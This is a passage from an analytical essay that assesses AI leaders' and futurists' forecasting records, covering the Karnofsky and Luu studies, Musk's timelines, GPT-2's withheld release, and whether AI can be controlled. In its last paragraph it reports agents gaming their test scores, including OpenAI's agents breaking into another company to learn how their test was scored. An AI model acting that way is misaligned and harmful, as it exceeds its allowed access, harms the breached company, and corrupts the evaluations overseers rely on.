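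Tetlock also found that people who explained everything by one big idea made less accurate predictions than those who drew on many. The pace of AI progress has been an exception so far, since people who put their faith in computing power predicted it well. But the consequences of AI also depend on governments, companies and voters.

Forecasts over decades are harder to judge. Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he called Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, with Clarke's in between. He concluded that the record gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. Most of these predictions came from interviews and magazine articles, and the writers probably put much less work into them than people now put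 into AI forecasts.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion later that year, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He graded well-known futurists and found that most were wrong nearly all the time. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of superintelligence, scored 7%. Luu thought the better forecasters knew their subject in detail, while the worse ones applied one favourite trend to everything. He also thought the grading of Karnofsky's evidence was too generous.

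Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly about how to score predictions. A prediction that people will "talk to their computers" by a certain year could count as right if a few people did so with poor results, or as wrong if most still typed. They also chose different futurists. Neither study therefore gives a success rate that can be applied to Amodei or Altman, and together they are a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who quotes one.

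### From speed to catastrophe

A judgement about catastrophe depends on when dangerous AI will arrive and on whether people will control it. The table mostly tests predictions about timing. A leader whose predictions have repeatedly been too early should probably choose later dates and lower his estimate of the risk by 2030, but he needn't lower his estimate of the risk once the technology exists.

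It might even need to rise. Musk's cars could handle most roads years before Tesla could run them without a driver, because the last rare failures were the hardest to remove. Someone who underestimated how long it takes to make a car reliable may also underestimate how long it takes to make a superintelligence safe. The same mistake would lead him to expect dangerous AI too soon and to be too hopeful about controlling it. This applies to anyone whose optimism depends on solving alignment on schedule, including Amodei.

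Predictions of danger are rarely specific enough to grade. In November 2014 Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or "10 years at most". By November 2024, nothing had happened that most people would describe that way. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Both examples suggest a tendency to expect danger too early. But OpenAI's mistake did almost no harm, and neither example shows that the larger fear is wrong, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will happen.

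Some warnings about how AI would go wrong have held up better than the predicted dates. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues described systems that find ways to get a high score without doing what their designers wanted. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company mainly to learn how their test was scored. The paper gave no date or probability, so it doesn't qualify for the table. Nobody has counted how many other warnings from that period came to nothing, but the paper is still better evidence of judgement about danger than any of Musk's statements about cars.
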